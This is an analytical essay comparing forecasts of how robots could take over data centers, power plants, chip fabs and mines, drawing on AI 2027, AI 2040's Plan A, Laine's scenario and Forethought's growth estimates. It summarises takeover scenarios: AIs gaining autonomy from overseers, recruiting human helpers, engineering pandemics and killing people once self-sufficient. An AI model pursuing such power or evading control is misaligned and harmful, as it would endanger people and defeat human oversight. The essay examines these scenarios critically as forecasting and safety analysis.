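Fabs and data-center upkeep are almost absent from the build-up. The chapters on 2028 to 2030 describe factories, weapons, laboratories and solar panels, but they don't mention anyone automating a fab or replacing a failed server. The notes to the two endings don't date either step. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the zones would build factory robots, self-driving vehicles, mining and construction robots, machine tools and ore-processing equipment. He didn't name chipmaking tools, which would have to come under his "specialised manufacturing equipment".

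The story still depends on many new chips. Under the 2029 deal, America replaces all the chips that run Agent-5 with new hardware that the American and Chinese AI systems designed together, and China does the same for its own AI. This requires making enough advanced processors for both countries' AI systems within about a year. AI 2027 doesn't specify whether the fabs are staffed by robots by then or still by Taiwanese technicians, although the killings in mid-2030 would end chip production if people were still essential to it.

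Data centers get slightly more attention. In November 2027, Agent-5 wins more autonomy partly by showing that it could optimize power plants and data centers, but software can do that without replacing the technicians. A note to the other ending, in which OpenBrain slows down, considers how an enemy might attack China's heavily guarded data-center zone, and lists the supply of incoming chips, the power and "the few humans involved". AI 2027 evidently assumes that a small human staff will remain there, but doesn't give its size or say when it could leave.

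The story leaves out upkeep, but another note suggests it is important. The robots are smarter than people while large AI systems in data centers control them over the internet. Without a connection, they fall back on smaller systems in their own bodies, which can handle most simple jobs. If a large data center failed, the robots that might repair it would lose much of their skill at the same time.

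The notes to the slowdown ending repeat the guess of a fivefold speedup, the car-factory arithmetic and the answer about mines. They add that OpenBrain could buy all the factories it needs with a fraction of a percent of its shares, and that factory owners are eager to become partners because they expect huge profits. The authors therefore expect much the same sequence, from converted factories to robots to new mines, whether AI seeks to seize power or people keep control.

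### Later dates for superintelligence

The authors explained in a note added to the AI 2027 site in November 2025 that 2027 was their single most likely year for the arrival of AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. Rodriguez's summary of the September 2025 interview doesn't match this. She gives Kokotajlo's median as 2027 at publication and 2029 by the time of the interview. He attributed the change mainly to a better forecasting model. He was also somewhat reassured by a METR trial in which AI assistants slowed down experienced programmers who believed they were working faster.

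By July 2026, his median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. This may not be a return to his earlier dates, because automated research comes before superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from the same month, assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive government action.

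These revisions all concern AI research, which is at the start of the chain. If superintelligence arrives in 2030 and the industrial gaps stay the same, takeover would come 31 months later, between the summer of 2032 and the summer of 2033. The revisions give no reason to change the time between converted factories and robot-run mines.

### Plan A and its limit on robots

*AI 2040* describes Plan A, which is what its authors think should happen. The US and China agree to slow AI research, publish how they train their models and let other countries catch up, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The authors put the chance of something like this at 5–20%. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that in the story, America makes only good choices while everyone else behaves naturally. The dates therefore partly reflect policy choices and are not a forecast of how fast industry would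 grow by default.

Under the policy, the countries in the deal confine AI-enabled industry to monitored special economic zones and let their production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favorable review, quotes a 2032 cap for the United States of 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit. Companies want so many more robots than the cap allows that a permit for one costs about $200,000.

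A permit price like that would give mine owners who pay low wages one more reason to wait while data centers installed robots. This is an inference from the price, and there is nothing in the passages quoted in the review about where the robots go.

The reviewer thinks the robot cap would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A limit per person would shrink China's lead in robots, the US would object to a limit based on existing numbers, and both sides would have to agree on what counts as a robot. The reviewer also expects the cap to slow growth significantly and would have guessed a higher price for permits.

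Even with these limits, American output grows by just over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, doubling about every 14 months. World GDP grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of about 70% a year, according to a footnote that a reader quotes under the AI Futures Project's announcement. The authors say they computed that figure with an economic model, but it depends heavily on limits that the negotiators in the story choose. The reviewer guesses 30–60% a year, despite expecting real governments to impose weaker restrictions than Plan A does.

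Permit sales also fund support for people who lose their jobs. Selling 80 million permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, about enough to pay every American the plan's 2032 "citizen's dividend" of $45,000. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid work. That suggests machines do most physical jobs by then, but some of the remaining workers could be in the fabs and power plants that AI depends on.

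### Robots before superintelligence

Plan A reverses part of the order in *AI 2027*, where superintelligence comes first and drives the production of robots. Under Plan A, the United States reaches its limit of 80 million robots in 2032, AI matches top human experts at almost every task around 2035, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. The American economy still doubles about every 14 months, not far from the yearly doubling the authors expected in an autonomous zone managed by superintelligence. They evidently think very fast industrial growth doesn't require superintelligence, which makes the fivefold speedup less important to their case than it first appears.

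The order of the four links is much less clear, because neither the announcement nor the reviews give a sequence for power plants, fabs, mines and robot factories. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* is much more favorable to Plan A than to the earlier scenario, but it says the AI Futures Project should have explained its robotics forecasts in more detail.

The limit on computing power implies that power plants and fabs would have to expand enormously by 2032, at the same time as the robot fleet. The notes to the earlier scenario allow about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 5 billion of them would draw 4,000 gigawatts, three times the total US generating capacity assumed for 2026. If chips became four times as efficient, they would still need about 1,000 gigawatts. The calculation doesn't show who would staff the plants and fabs.

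The robot cap is partly meant to stop a country from quickly rebuilding its fabs if the deal collapses. The deal includes ways to destroy new computing power in that case, so that nobody can race ahead with chips built during the truce, but a country with a vast robot workforce could undo this by rebuilding. The reviewer considers this danger small at the start of the deal and larger each year after. On this view, robots' ability to build fabs grows with the size of the fleet, which puts robot factories ahead of robot-built fabs. The reviewer is describing the construction of fabs, and running one without people is a separate problem.

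### The circle of robots and compute

Plan A needs robots to build the power plants and fabs needed to make and run billions of chips, and it needs better AI, running on those chips, to make the robots capable. Critics call the argument circular because rapid growth in robots justifies the growth in computing power, which justifies the AI progress that makes the robots possible. If shortages of grid connections, memory chips or fab equipment lasted for years, or if robots stayed unreliable in unfamiliar situations, both halves of the argument would fail.

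Defenders of the scenario accept that these bottlenecks exist but don't think they are severe enough to rule out the growth it describes. They also argue that progress in robots goes along with progress in AI research, so anyone who believes AI companies are close to fully automating their research should also believe the companies are probably close to robots that can build and run power plants, fabs and mines.

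Every account of an industrial explosion contains a feedback loop, which isn't a fallacy as long as the loop can start with the chips that people are able to make. Kokotajlo says that AI companies have been increasing the computing power they use for training about threefold a year, with ordinary workers and managers. If good enough robots needed ten times as much computing power as assumed, people could supply it at that pace in about two more years, and the loop would start later. A shortage of know-how would be harder to fix with chips. Even folding sheet metal, which sounds basic, is very difficult for a machine to learn, and factories depend on many such tasks.

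Kokotajlo's own views give a reason to doubt the claim that robots and AI research advance together. He thinks the strongest remaining candidate for a barrier to AI progress is that AI needs far more data than a person does, but that this matters less for AI research, where companies can generate data in bulk. Robots learn partly from slow and expensive physical trials, so companies could automate their research while robots still lagged behind.

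In the race ending, superintelligence closes that gap because the scenario assumes it learns from as little data as a person does. Plan A forbids superintelligence until 2040, yet its American robot fleet reaches 80 million in 2032. It therefore relies either on AI that is not yet as good as top human experts learning physical work quickly, or on early robots being useful enough that companies deploy them in large numbers and collect data as they work.

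## Other scenarios: takeover first, or robots spreading job by job

In *AI 2027*, the AI attacks only once it no longer needs human labor. Some writers put the takeover earlier, while people still do much of the physical work. Others leave out the attack and describe robots spreading from one occupation to the next.

### Takeover while people still do the work

In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), a story that begins in early 2025, a model called U3 emerges from a loop in which AI improves itself. It soon automates research at the company that built it. People there worry about its goals, but commercial and geopolitical competition keeps them from acting. U3 becomes superintelligent, provokes a war between the major powers and then uses engineered diseases to make society collapse. It rebuilds from hidden industrial bases prepared beforehand, with the help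 of people it has recruited, and outgrows what is left of the world's governments. Eventually it confines the few survivors to places it controls.

The old economy therefore collapses while U3 still uses human help. This is consistent with Ajeya Cotra's point that an AI can't safely kill everyone until it is self-sufficient, because some people survive and some of them work for U3. The story takes about two years, less than the 31 months between the last American model and the killings in *AI 2027*.

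Collapse makes the collaborators harder to replace, since the bases can no longer buy parts from the rest of the world. As an invented example, suppose the bases start with 10,000 robots and need 10 million to run power plants, fabs and mines by themselves, which takes ten doublings. If the number of robots doubles every year, the bases need human help for a decade, and if a tenth of their remaining chips fail each year without replacement, only about 35% still work at the end. If it doubles every four months, the bases need help for a little over three years, and about 70% of the chips still work at the end.

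A collapse would probably also change the order of the links. The bases would need electricity and repairs immediately. They could put off making chips for as long as salvaged processors lasted, and mining for even longer, because abandoned cars, buildings and power lines would hold far more refined metal than a small robot economy could use. Chipmaking would be the hardest to restart, because many of the technicians with unwritten knowledge of their machines might be dead and the chipmakers' suppliers would be gone. This order is an inference from Clymer's story, and it would be different if the AI took over without wrecking the economy.

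In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky made an early argument that AI could take over while it still had human helpers. He argued that AI systems no more capable than people could win if there were enough of them. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies for about a year. These copies would lack bodies, but they could recruit human allies and acquire robots. His argument doesn't require an automated supply chain. Cotra's later definition of self-sufficiency can be used to test when such an AI population could do without its human allies.

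In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the biological attack in *AI 2027* is far from certain to succeed, and he asks what would happen if both sides had powerful AI instead of only the attacker. The objection is stronger against an early takeover, because an AI that attacks before it has its own robot economy faces defenders who may still control most of the world's power plants and factories. Waiting, as the AI does in *AI 2027*, removes that disadvantage but gives the defenders more time to prepare.

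### How much weight one takeover story can bear

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also tell a takeover story in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the story, a company called Galvanic finishes training an advanced reasoning model named Sable, according to SuperSummary's study guide. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the book's online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, that the story isn't a prediction. Each choice they made may be plausible alone, but a path that depends on several such choices becomes unlikely. If a story needed ten independent steps and each had an 80% chance, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 11%.

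They still think the outcome is easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to the same place. To show this, they include several options at some points in the Sable story. The order of events in that story is therefore weak evidence about which link machines would take over first. Clymer's story calls for similar caution, because a reader can find each step plausible and still doubt that they would all happen within two years.

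According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, people at MIRI think the public is tired of cautious messages and might act against AI if someone made the case plainly. The story is written partly to persuade, and it can do that without a careful account of who runs the power plants.

### From human hands to robots

In a short passage of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected factories to go from human management to AI directing human workers, and soon afterwards to robots alone. He thought the main obstacle in robotics was software, and that automated AI researchers could probably overcome it. Economic growth might then reach 30% a year or more. At 30%, an economy doubles about every two years and eight months, much more slowly than in *AI 2027*, though he thought several doublings a year were possible.

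Aschenbrenner gave reasons for his order of events but didn't calculate how long each stage would take. Later, the AI Futures Project put dates on the stage of AI-directed labor, and Damon Binder used input-output tables to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow.

*Android Dreams* (2025) expects a slower pace. It draws on conversations with researchers and on its author's experience at Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot program, and at the robotics company Dyna. *Android Dreams* calls robotics the hardest area of AI but says several new methods offer clear ways to reach general-purpose robots. It predicts that robots run by AI models will account for half of the world's GDP by 2045. American fear of Chinese manufacturing adds to the incentive to build the robots.

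If we assume that such robots produced one-thousandth as much as the rest of the economy in 2025, that ratio would have to double about every two years to meet that forecast, rising about 1,000-fold by 2045. The AI Futures Project expects a robot economy to need its own mines and energy supply at roughly the point where it produces half of world GDP. Combining the two forecasts would put that point in 2045, about fifteen years later than in *AI 2027*.

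### Laine's decade between software and robots

In Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* (2025), AI automates most software work in 2026 and 2027, and OpenAI has replaced almost all its staff by 2030. By then AI is far better than people at mathematics and programming, but only about human level at long projects whose success is hard to measure. Robots can't do most physical jobs until around 2034.

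Laine attributes the gap mainly to a lack of data. Engineers can test a program in seconds, but a robot learns to handle objects partly by handling them, so companies have to place fleets of robots in many different buildings. Simulation helps, but companies still need real trials. AI does all the programming and much of the design, which makes robotics progress about twice as fast, far less than the fivefold speedup behind the factories in *AI 2027*.

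The same shortage explains why robots arrive one job at a time. In the late 2020s, the best opportunity for a human founder is to find a physical task that AI can't yet do, hire people to do it on AI's behalf, and use recordings of their work to train robots to replace them. This reliance on recordings could slow automation in remote or dangerous places, where few people are available to record, though Laine doesn't draw that conclusion.

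The first robots go to rich people's homes, Tesla's factories, Amazon's warehouses and the loading docks of logistics centers. Most have a roughly human shape, because existing workplaces suit human bodies and mass-producing one design lowers its cost fastest. Some stand on four legs, since walking on two is hard. Other companies sell specialized machines, such as robots that clean windows or repair pipes from inside. Laine thinks both approaches could work, but the companies making general-purpose robots have more money, and their leaders expect robots to improve with more data, as language models did.

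In Laine's scenario, OpenAI delivers about 15,000 household robots in 2029 and reaches a rate of a million a year in late 2031, so its output doubles about every five months. The industry's total capacity grows about fourfold a year in the early 2030s, which is also the ceiling the AI Futures Project proposes in Plan A. Factories ship 40 million humanoids in 2033, which at fourfold growth implies about 10 million in 2032. *AI 2027* reaches a slightly higher annual rate at the end of 2028, so Laine's robot build-up is about four years behind it, even though AI systems in his scenario have automated much of their own research by 2028.

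In this scenario, white-collar automation alone doesn't cause an economic explosion. American GDP grows by only about 5% a year in 2031 and 2032, partly because companies keep employees who now do little except approve what AI decides. The larger jump in growth comes after robots start making robots.

### The power plants, chips and mines in Laine's 2030s

In Laine's scenario, robots do every step of production in the most advanced robot factories by 2033, and AI adjusts the entire line as it runs. Over the next year or so, robots appear in many other shapes. By 2034, they could in principle do all the work in construction, assembly, farming, solar-panel installation, plumbing, industrial machine repair and electrical utilities. So after years of automating one task after another, many jobs become automatable at about the same time. Cotra expects the same pattern if robots acquire general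 skills.

"In principle" means that this is a claim about capability. In practice, energy, raw materials, land and regulation limit how many robots companies can build and use. American politics also affects who gets them. About 100,000 people lose their jobs directly to robots in the months before the 2032 election, and Congress then passes a law that requires robot makers to sell services to consumers through local owners, each licensed for one territory. In Laine's example, a man in Arizona borrows money to buy ten plumbing robots and rents them out to his neighbors while AI handles the business.

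The law exempts defense and mining, so a mining company could buy robots directly from the manufacturer, while a homeowner with a leaking pipe would have to go to a license holder. That weakens the usual argument that mines automate late because their workers are cheap. Laine doesn't say when the first mine runs without human workers, though. In his scenario, Chinese companies extract resources across Siberia to supply China's robot factories, but he doesn't say how much of the labor is human.

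Electricity gets only slightly more attention. The 2034 list includes utility work and solar installation, but not operating power stations or supplying their fuel. It also omits data-center technicians, unless industrial machine repair includes replacing failed servers. Robots that can repair factory machinery could probably do much of the technicians' work, but finding a fault in a cluster of thousands of processors is a different problem from replacing the faulty part.

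Laine treats chips mainly as a contest between countries. In the scenario, the United States sets a goal of making all its own semiconductors by 2033, and in 2034 it is only slightly behind schedule. The goal doesn't require automation, so American technicians could still be working in every fab. Even independence from foreign suppliers is doubtful, because in 2029 Washington agrees to stop trying to create an American rival to ASML, the Dutch lithography company. Unless American fabs found another source, they would still need Dutch equipment.

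Laine measures the total robot workforce in human-worker equivalents, counting each humanoid as two people because it works longer hours. The workforce grows from about 1 billion in 2035 to 3 billion in 2036, then to 15 billion, 90 billion, 600 billion and finally 4.5 trillion in 2040. Its doubling time falls from seven to eight months to about four. Binder's fully automated economy doubles roughly once a year, so Laine's robots end up multiplying about three times as fast.

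Growth slows slightly in 2036 because of limited resources, then speeds up again in 2037. Laine doesn't explain how the shortage eases, although new mines, better materials or more efficient robots could all contribute. Mining matters most at this stage, because at this scale a lack of metal, energy or land can stop additional robots from adding much output. The robot workforce grows about 4,500-fold between 2035 and 2040, while the value of manufacturing output in 2040 is somewhat over 1,000 times its 2025 level. Many robots may be doing other work, but the comparison suggests that labor no longer limits production.

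The closest thing to a closed supply loop before 2040 is on Mars. By 2037, American and Chinese factories there have no people in them and are building more factories, which Laine expects to cover the planet by 2055. They may still import parts, most likely advanced chips, because these are light and hard to make.

### Losing control without a takeover

In Laine's story, people hand decisions over to AI without any AI seizing power, because those who compete using AI get ahead of those who don't. Governments fear falling behind rival countries, and wealthy owners fear falling behind one another. By 2040, people still own companies and hold office on paper, but AI makes almost all the decisions. Robots run large areas such as the Sahara and Antarctica with no human involvement. Elsewhere, AI bureaucracies keep human institutions in place, and people probably couldn't dismantle them if they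 tried.

In this scenario, physical automation comes before the final loss of control, as it does in *AI 2027*, but there is no date on which people could have noticed a takeover. AI's dependence on human workers also stops protecting people before the scenario's last stage. Around 2030, security officials in the United States and China worry less about a devastating pandemic because they think their regimes could survive even if most of the population died. That confidence looks premature, because OpenAI, with half the market for household robots, reaches a rate of only a million a year in late 2031, and fleets able to replace workers across the economy are several years away.

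Laine argues for the order of events from data, costs and political pressure, but he asserts the individual years without arguing for them. His robot totals illustrate a growth rate he chose. The table lists when each kind of work reaches its stage in his scenario and why.

| Work or event | Date in Laine's scenario | What happens by then | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot factories | 2033 | Robots do every step in the most advanced plants | Falling costs and AI control of the whole line |
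| Construction and machine repair | By 2034 | Robots could do all the work in principle | More training data and more types of robot |
| Power | By 2034 | Robots could do utility work and install solar panels; plant operation not stated | More training data and more types of robot |
| Chip fabrication | Around 2034 | The US nearly makes all its own chips; automation of fab work not stated | Rivalry with China |
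| Data-center upkeep | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mining | Not stated | Mining robots eventually supply metal for more mining robots | Demand from the robot build-up |
| Loss of human control | By 2040 | AI makes nearly all important decisions | Competition between countries and between owners |

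## Forethought's three stages of industrial growth

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, describe three stages of an industrial explosion but don't date them, unlike Laine, who gives a year for most of his events. In their May 2025 model, AI first directs human workers. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots, and eventually machines too small to see do the building. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

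### Why physical work comes second

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion because they think AI will automate mental work before physical work. Mental work, especially AI research, covers a narrower range of tasks. People also leave records of it, such as documents and meeting notes, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. And work on a computer avoids many practical problems of the physical world. They argue for this order without calculations, but their point about data is also Laine's main reason for putting robots years behind software.

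Davidson and Hadshar also expect the industrial explosion to go more slowly once it starts. According to Forethought, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Combined, these gains amount to a doubling about every eight months. Davidson and Hadshar think robot technology doubles in efficiency only every one to four years. They cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs had recently fallen by 40% a year, a rate that halves them in 1.4 years. The bank had earlier forecast falls of only 15–20% a year.

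Robots also take longer to copy than AI models. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful model once it is trained, but it would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design. Training a model takes months, while a complex factory usually takes more than a year to build. The lag would be shorter if companies had already made many robots whose bodies were better than their software, because a new model could then improve the whole fleet overnight. Lee's doubts about robot hands are a reason not to assume that robot bodies will be ahead of their software.

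### Ten times the output from human workers

The first stage comes early because it needs only advances in AI's mental abilities. AI could advise each worker in real time, use data from workers' phones and other sensors to redesign whole factories, and coordinate many people on one complicated project. Davidson and Hadshar think companies could in principle introduce this quickly, though regulation and people's willingness to adapt would affect the pace. They expect many people to be doing physical work by then, because AI would have made their mental work worthless.

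Forethought estimates that physical output would rise about tenfold. Better-directed workers would produce about twice as much, better-run organizations about three times as much, and the number of manual workers would double as people left office jobs. Multiplying these gives a twelvefold increase, which Davidson and Hadshar round to ten.

Forethought takes the first factor from studies of manual jobs, which suggest that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. The second comes from comparisons between firms, in which a firm two standard deviations above the average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive, depending on the study. Forethought doesn't use a more extreme firm because AI without good robots would improve a firm's planning much faster than its equipment. The third factor isn't based on data.

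The estimated gain ranges from about 2.6 times, using the lowest figures for workers and firms and no new workers, to about 15 times, using the highest figures and a doubled workforce. The worker and firm factors overlap, since some firms are more productive because they hire better workers, so multiplying the factors counts that advantage twice. The manual workforce also cannot double in a country where most people already do manual work. However, Davidson and Hadshar allow that the gain could be larger, because AI might get more out of people than even the best workers manage today.

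The gain would also differ between industries. Better instructions can help a crew build a power station faster, but they can't get more electricity from a turbine already at full power. Much of a fab's output likewise depends on its machines. Directed labor would therefore probably speed up building power plants and fabs more than running them, and an average tenfold gain would be a poor estimate for either.

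The gain from directed labor also happens only once. A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, and output then stops growing unless something else changes, because people can only work so efficiently. Davidson and Hadshar don't estimate how long this first stage would last, so their model doesn't specify the time between directed labor and robot factories.

### From directed workers to robot factories

In the second stage, robots and other machines gradually replace the AI-directed workers. People keep the tasks where they have the strongest advantage, until robots are better than the best human workers at everything. Davidson and Hadshar think such robots must be physically possible, because human bodies already do the work and evolution, a blind search, is unlikely to have found the best possible design.

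The first stage could help bring on the second by producing recordings of physical work, which train the robots in Laine's scenario. The electric carmaker Rivian already does something similar. Its chief executive, RJ Scaringe, who also founded Mind Robotics, says in Big Technology's *Rivian CEO* that plant workers wear cameras to collect data for his robots' AI models. He counts about 6,000 robots and 7,000 people in a Rivian plant and thinks more advanced robots could do all the people's jobs. But he expects the change to take several decades because industrial work is so complex. His slow forecast is more credible because he sells robots and has reason to promise a faster change.

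Davidson and Hadshar imagine many factories forming a closed supply loop, rather than individual robots copying themselves. Many of the first robots may be humanoid because today's equipment is designed for people. Later machines and robots could be designed to suit each other.

In the first of Forethought's three stages, people do the physical work in data centers, power plants, fabs and mines, and by the end of the second, machines do all of it. The model treats this transition as a falling human share of all physical labor, so it gives no order for automating power, fabs and mines. The last human tasks might be in a fab, where much of the knowledge is unwritten, or in a mine, where labor is cheap, and the model fits either case.

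Davidson and Hadshar come closer to giving an order when they suggest that the first autonomous robots may specialize in making more robots, because that work would be so valuable. Robot assembly might then be automated before most other industries. But robots also need chips, electricity and metal, and the suggestion doesn't imply which of those supply industries would be automated next.

### How long a factory takes to replace itself

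The speed of the second stage depends on the doubling time of robots and other machines. Forethought estimates this doubling time in two ways, both assuming today's machinery and plentiful AI to control it.

The first method divides the value of a factory's buildings and equipment by the value it adds each year. A $1 billion factory that adds $500 million a year, in the form of new factories and machines, could replace itself in two years.

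Davidson and Hadshar, citing the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, put American manufacturing's value added in 2022 at $2.6 billion and its physical capital at $5.4 billion. Both figures must be in trillions, since manufacturing makes up roughly a tenth of an economy that produced more than $25 trillion that year. The misprint doesn't affect the ratio between the two.

Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives 2.1 years, but this assumes that new factories stand idle until the whole stock has doubled. If every new machine starts work immediately and all its output goes into more machines, the stock grows continuously at 2.6 / 5.4, or 0.48 a year, so it doubles in ln 2 / 0.48, or 1.4 years.

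Construction delays cancel out this improvement. If a new factory takes *L* years to build, the growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = 0.48 × e^(−*gL*). A one-year delay raises the doubling time from 1.4 years back to 2.0, and a two-year delay raises it to 2.5. Davidson and Hadshar note that determined companies have built ambitious factories in under a year.

Forethought mentions two more adjustments and thinks these would more than cancel out. Labor makes up very roughly half of the cost of producing physical capital, and robots wouldn't be free. On the other hand, automated factories could run day and night.

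Davidson and Hadshar therefore start from a doubling time of about two years. They assume that brilliant AI managers would shorten it by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. Their estimate for directed labor was a factor of six from better workers and better-run firms together, but they lowered it here because building factories quickly is hard. The two-year figure is computed from economic data, but the reduction to a year or less depends on a factor they chose by judgment.

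The method also leaves out mines and power stations, which the factories would need more of as they multiplied, though it does count fabs as part of manufacturing. If, to use invented numbers, such suppliers contributed a quarter of the value of each new machine and had $4 of capital for every $1 of value they added in a year, the doubling time with continuous reinvestment would rise from 1.4 years to 1.8. Binder's yearly doubling includes these suppliers, but it isn't fully independent support, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting their first method.

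### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

For their second estimate, Forethought's researchers imagine that humanoid robots as capable as people appear tomorrow at today's prices. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with AI directing it, produce twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

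Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short, because the $100,000 price covers only a small share of the factory's cost, which the owner spreads over many years. If robots doubled every year, a new factory would have to pay for itself in one year instead of perhaps ten, so each robot would have to cover ten times as much of the factory's cost. With a doubling time of two years, each robot would have to cover five times as much.

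Forethought considers two years long enough for a robot to pay for itself because it would produce six times as much value in that time as in five months. This is a small error, as the correct multiple is 4.8. But the conclusion nearly holds even in the worst case, where factory costs make up the robot's entire price. The robot would then cost $500,000 and earn $480,000 in two years. If factory costs were 30% of the price, it would break even after about 15 months.

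Building faster also costs more. A factory now takes one to two years to build, and a five-month doubling time would require new ones within weeks. These corrections raise the estimated doubling time to one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar then lower it to about a year or less, because AI could do the engineering and office work that may make up half of a robot's cost today.

They give this method less weight than the first, with good reason. A worker's wage partly reflects the machines and buildings the worker uses, so a robot without them would produce much less. The value of each robot's work would also fall as robots became common. Scaringe suggests a much lower price than $240,000. He told Big Technology that a manufacturer would readily pay $50,000 a year for a robot that worked three shifts. At that price, a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in two years. He was describing an easy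 sale, so the work is probably worth more than $50,000 a year to the buyer.

### One year or a few

Davidson and Hadshar give different estimates of how long the first doubling would take. In the main text, they estimate "on the order of a year", and in an appendix they summarize their two methods as giving about one year each. At the end of that appendix, they estimate "a few years, rather than months or decades". They then use one year again to calculate how fast robots might eventually multiply.

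The longer figure is odd because it comes after two reasons to expect real growth to be faster than in Davidson and Hadshar's calculations. People would help make the first robots, and companies could convert existing factories before they had to build new ones. But Davidson and Hadshar also cite solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, whose numbers have doubled about every two years. The world's robots most recently took six years to double in number.

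The difference matters for any scenario with dates, because a million robots would become 32 million in five years if they doubled every year, but only about 3 million if they doubled every three years. The economic data support a doubling time of one and a half to two and a half years before counting any speedup from AI managers, so a yearly doubling is closer to the optimistic end of the calculation than to its middle.

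### Why each doubling might come sooner

If robot technology stayed the same and resources did not run out, robots would multiply at a constant rate. But industries usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them, a pattern known as an *experience curve*. Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories can make twice as many in a given time, so the growth rate doubles.

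They had no trustworthy data for robots, so they collected figures from other industries.

| Industry | Doublings needed to halve costs |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Farming | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Moore's law (computer chips) | 0.2 |
| Robots, estimated by ARK Invest without published data | 1 |

From these, Forethought concludes that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. The number of robots would rise 512-fold in five years and three months, compared with about 38-fold if the growth rate stayed the same. If the pattern continued,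 there would be infinitely many robots by the end of the sixth year, so physical limits would have to end the pattern.

The figures for farming, the whole economy and Moore's law come from a study that measured cumulative research spending, not units produced. Davidson and Hadshar assume that each doubling of robots would also double total research on robots. They consider this reasonable because more robots provide more data and can run more experiments. If research grew more slowly than the number of robots, growth would take longer to speed up.

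Lower costs also don't remove construction delays. In the factory calculation above, a one-year building delay gave a doubling time of 2.0 years. If machines then cost half as much but factories still took a year to build, the doubling time would fall to about 1.25 years rather than halving to 1 year.

The table matters for the four links because energy industries have learned more slowly than hardware industries. As an invented example, suppose the cost of robots halves with every doubling, while the cost of power plants halves only with every fifth doubling. After five doublings, robots would cost a thirty-second of their starting cost and power plants would cost half. Power would then hold back growth even if robots already ran every plant. Davidson and Hadshar calculate the final speed only for robots, and they warn that any kind of factory, machine or infrastructure with a less favorable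 curve could slow down the whole system.

### What fruit flies can show

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast machines might eventually multiply by looking at how fast organisms do. Some bacteria double within hours but may be too simple to build anything complex. Fruit flies, which have brains, reach adulthood in seven days and lay up to 100 eggs a day. A single pair could become 202 adults in eight days, a doubling time of little more than a day. Rats are a more cautious comparison, and in good conditions their numbers double in about six weeks. From these examples, Forethought takes a doubling time of days or weeks as the fastest machines might reach.

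Davidson and Hadshar admit that flies are weak and, unlike computer chips, can't follow arbitrary instructions. A useful machine would have to stop copying itself at some point and build other things, either by instinct or on orders from AI.

They then check whether robots could become that fast before raw materials or energy ran short. They guess that raw materials won't limit growth, since the world has always got around shortages, but that energy eventually will. If each robot used 100 watts, about as much as a human body, 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion of them. Fewer than 100,000 humanoids existed when they wrote, so production could grow about a billionfold. Over that much growth, their experience curves would cut the doubling time from a year to a few days in the conservative case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the fastest.

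No factory could copy itself in under a second, which suggests that experience curves are unreliable when extrapolated over a billionfold increase. If growth began with 100 million robots instead of 100,000, there would be room for only a millionfold increase. The doubling time would then be about three weeks in the conservative case and about four days in the middle case. Davidson and Hadshar note that starting closer to the limit would reduce the maximum speed.

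Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts fruit flies as proof that physical things can double very quickly but considers them weak evidence about AI, partly because a critic can always point to a different animal. In Davidson and Hadshar's own examples, choosing flies rather than rats changes the speed limit by a factor of more than 30.

Epoch AI recommends choosing a specific technology, stating what the AI can do and how many copies there are, and estimating how long the AI would need. It cites rockets as a precedent: in 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. Epoch AI concedes that it picked successful examples, and that failed predictions of this kind might make the method look worse. The only example it could think of in public work on AI was Binder's design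 for a solar power system that could double within weeks.

This criticism applies most strongly to Forethought's third stage, *nanotechnology*, in which atom-scale machines build a wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar argue that smaller objects are faster to build. A cube a tenth as wide has ten times as much surface for its volume, so it can take in material proportionally faster. This suggests engineers will keep making machines smaller, but it doesn't establish that atom-sized builders can work or how long AI would need to invent them. The argument supports putting nanotechnology last if ordinary robots have to build the tools for it. An AI that could develop nanotechnology from laboratory work, as Cotra thinks possible, might skip the second stage.

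### Davidson's views in 2026

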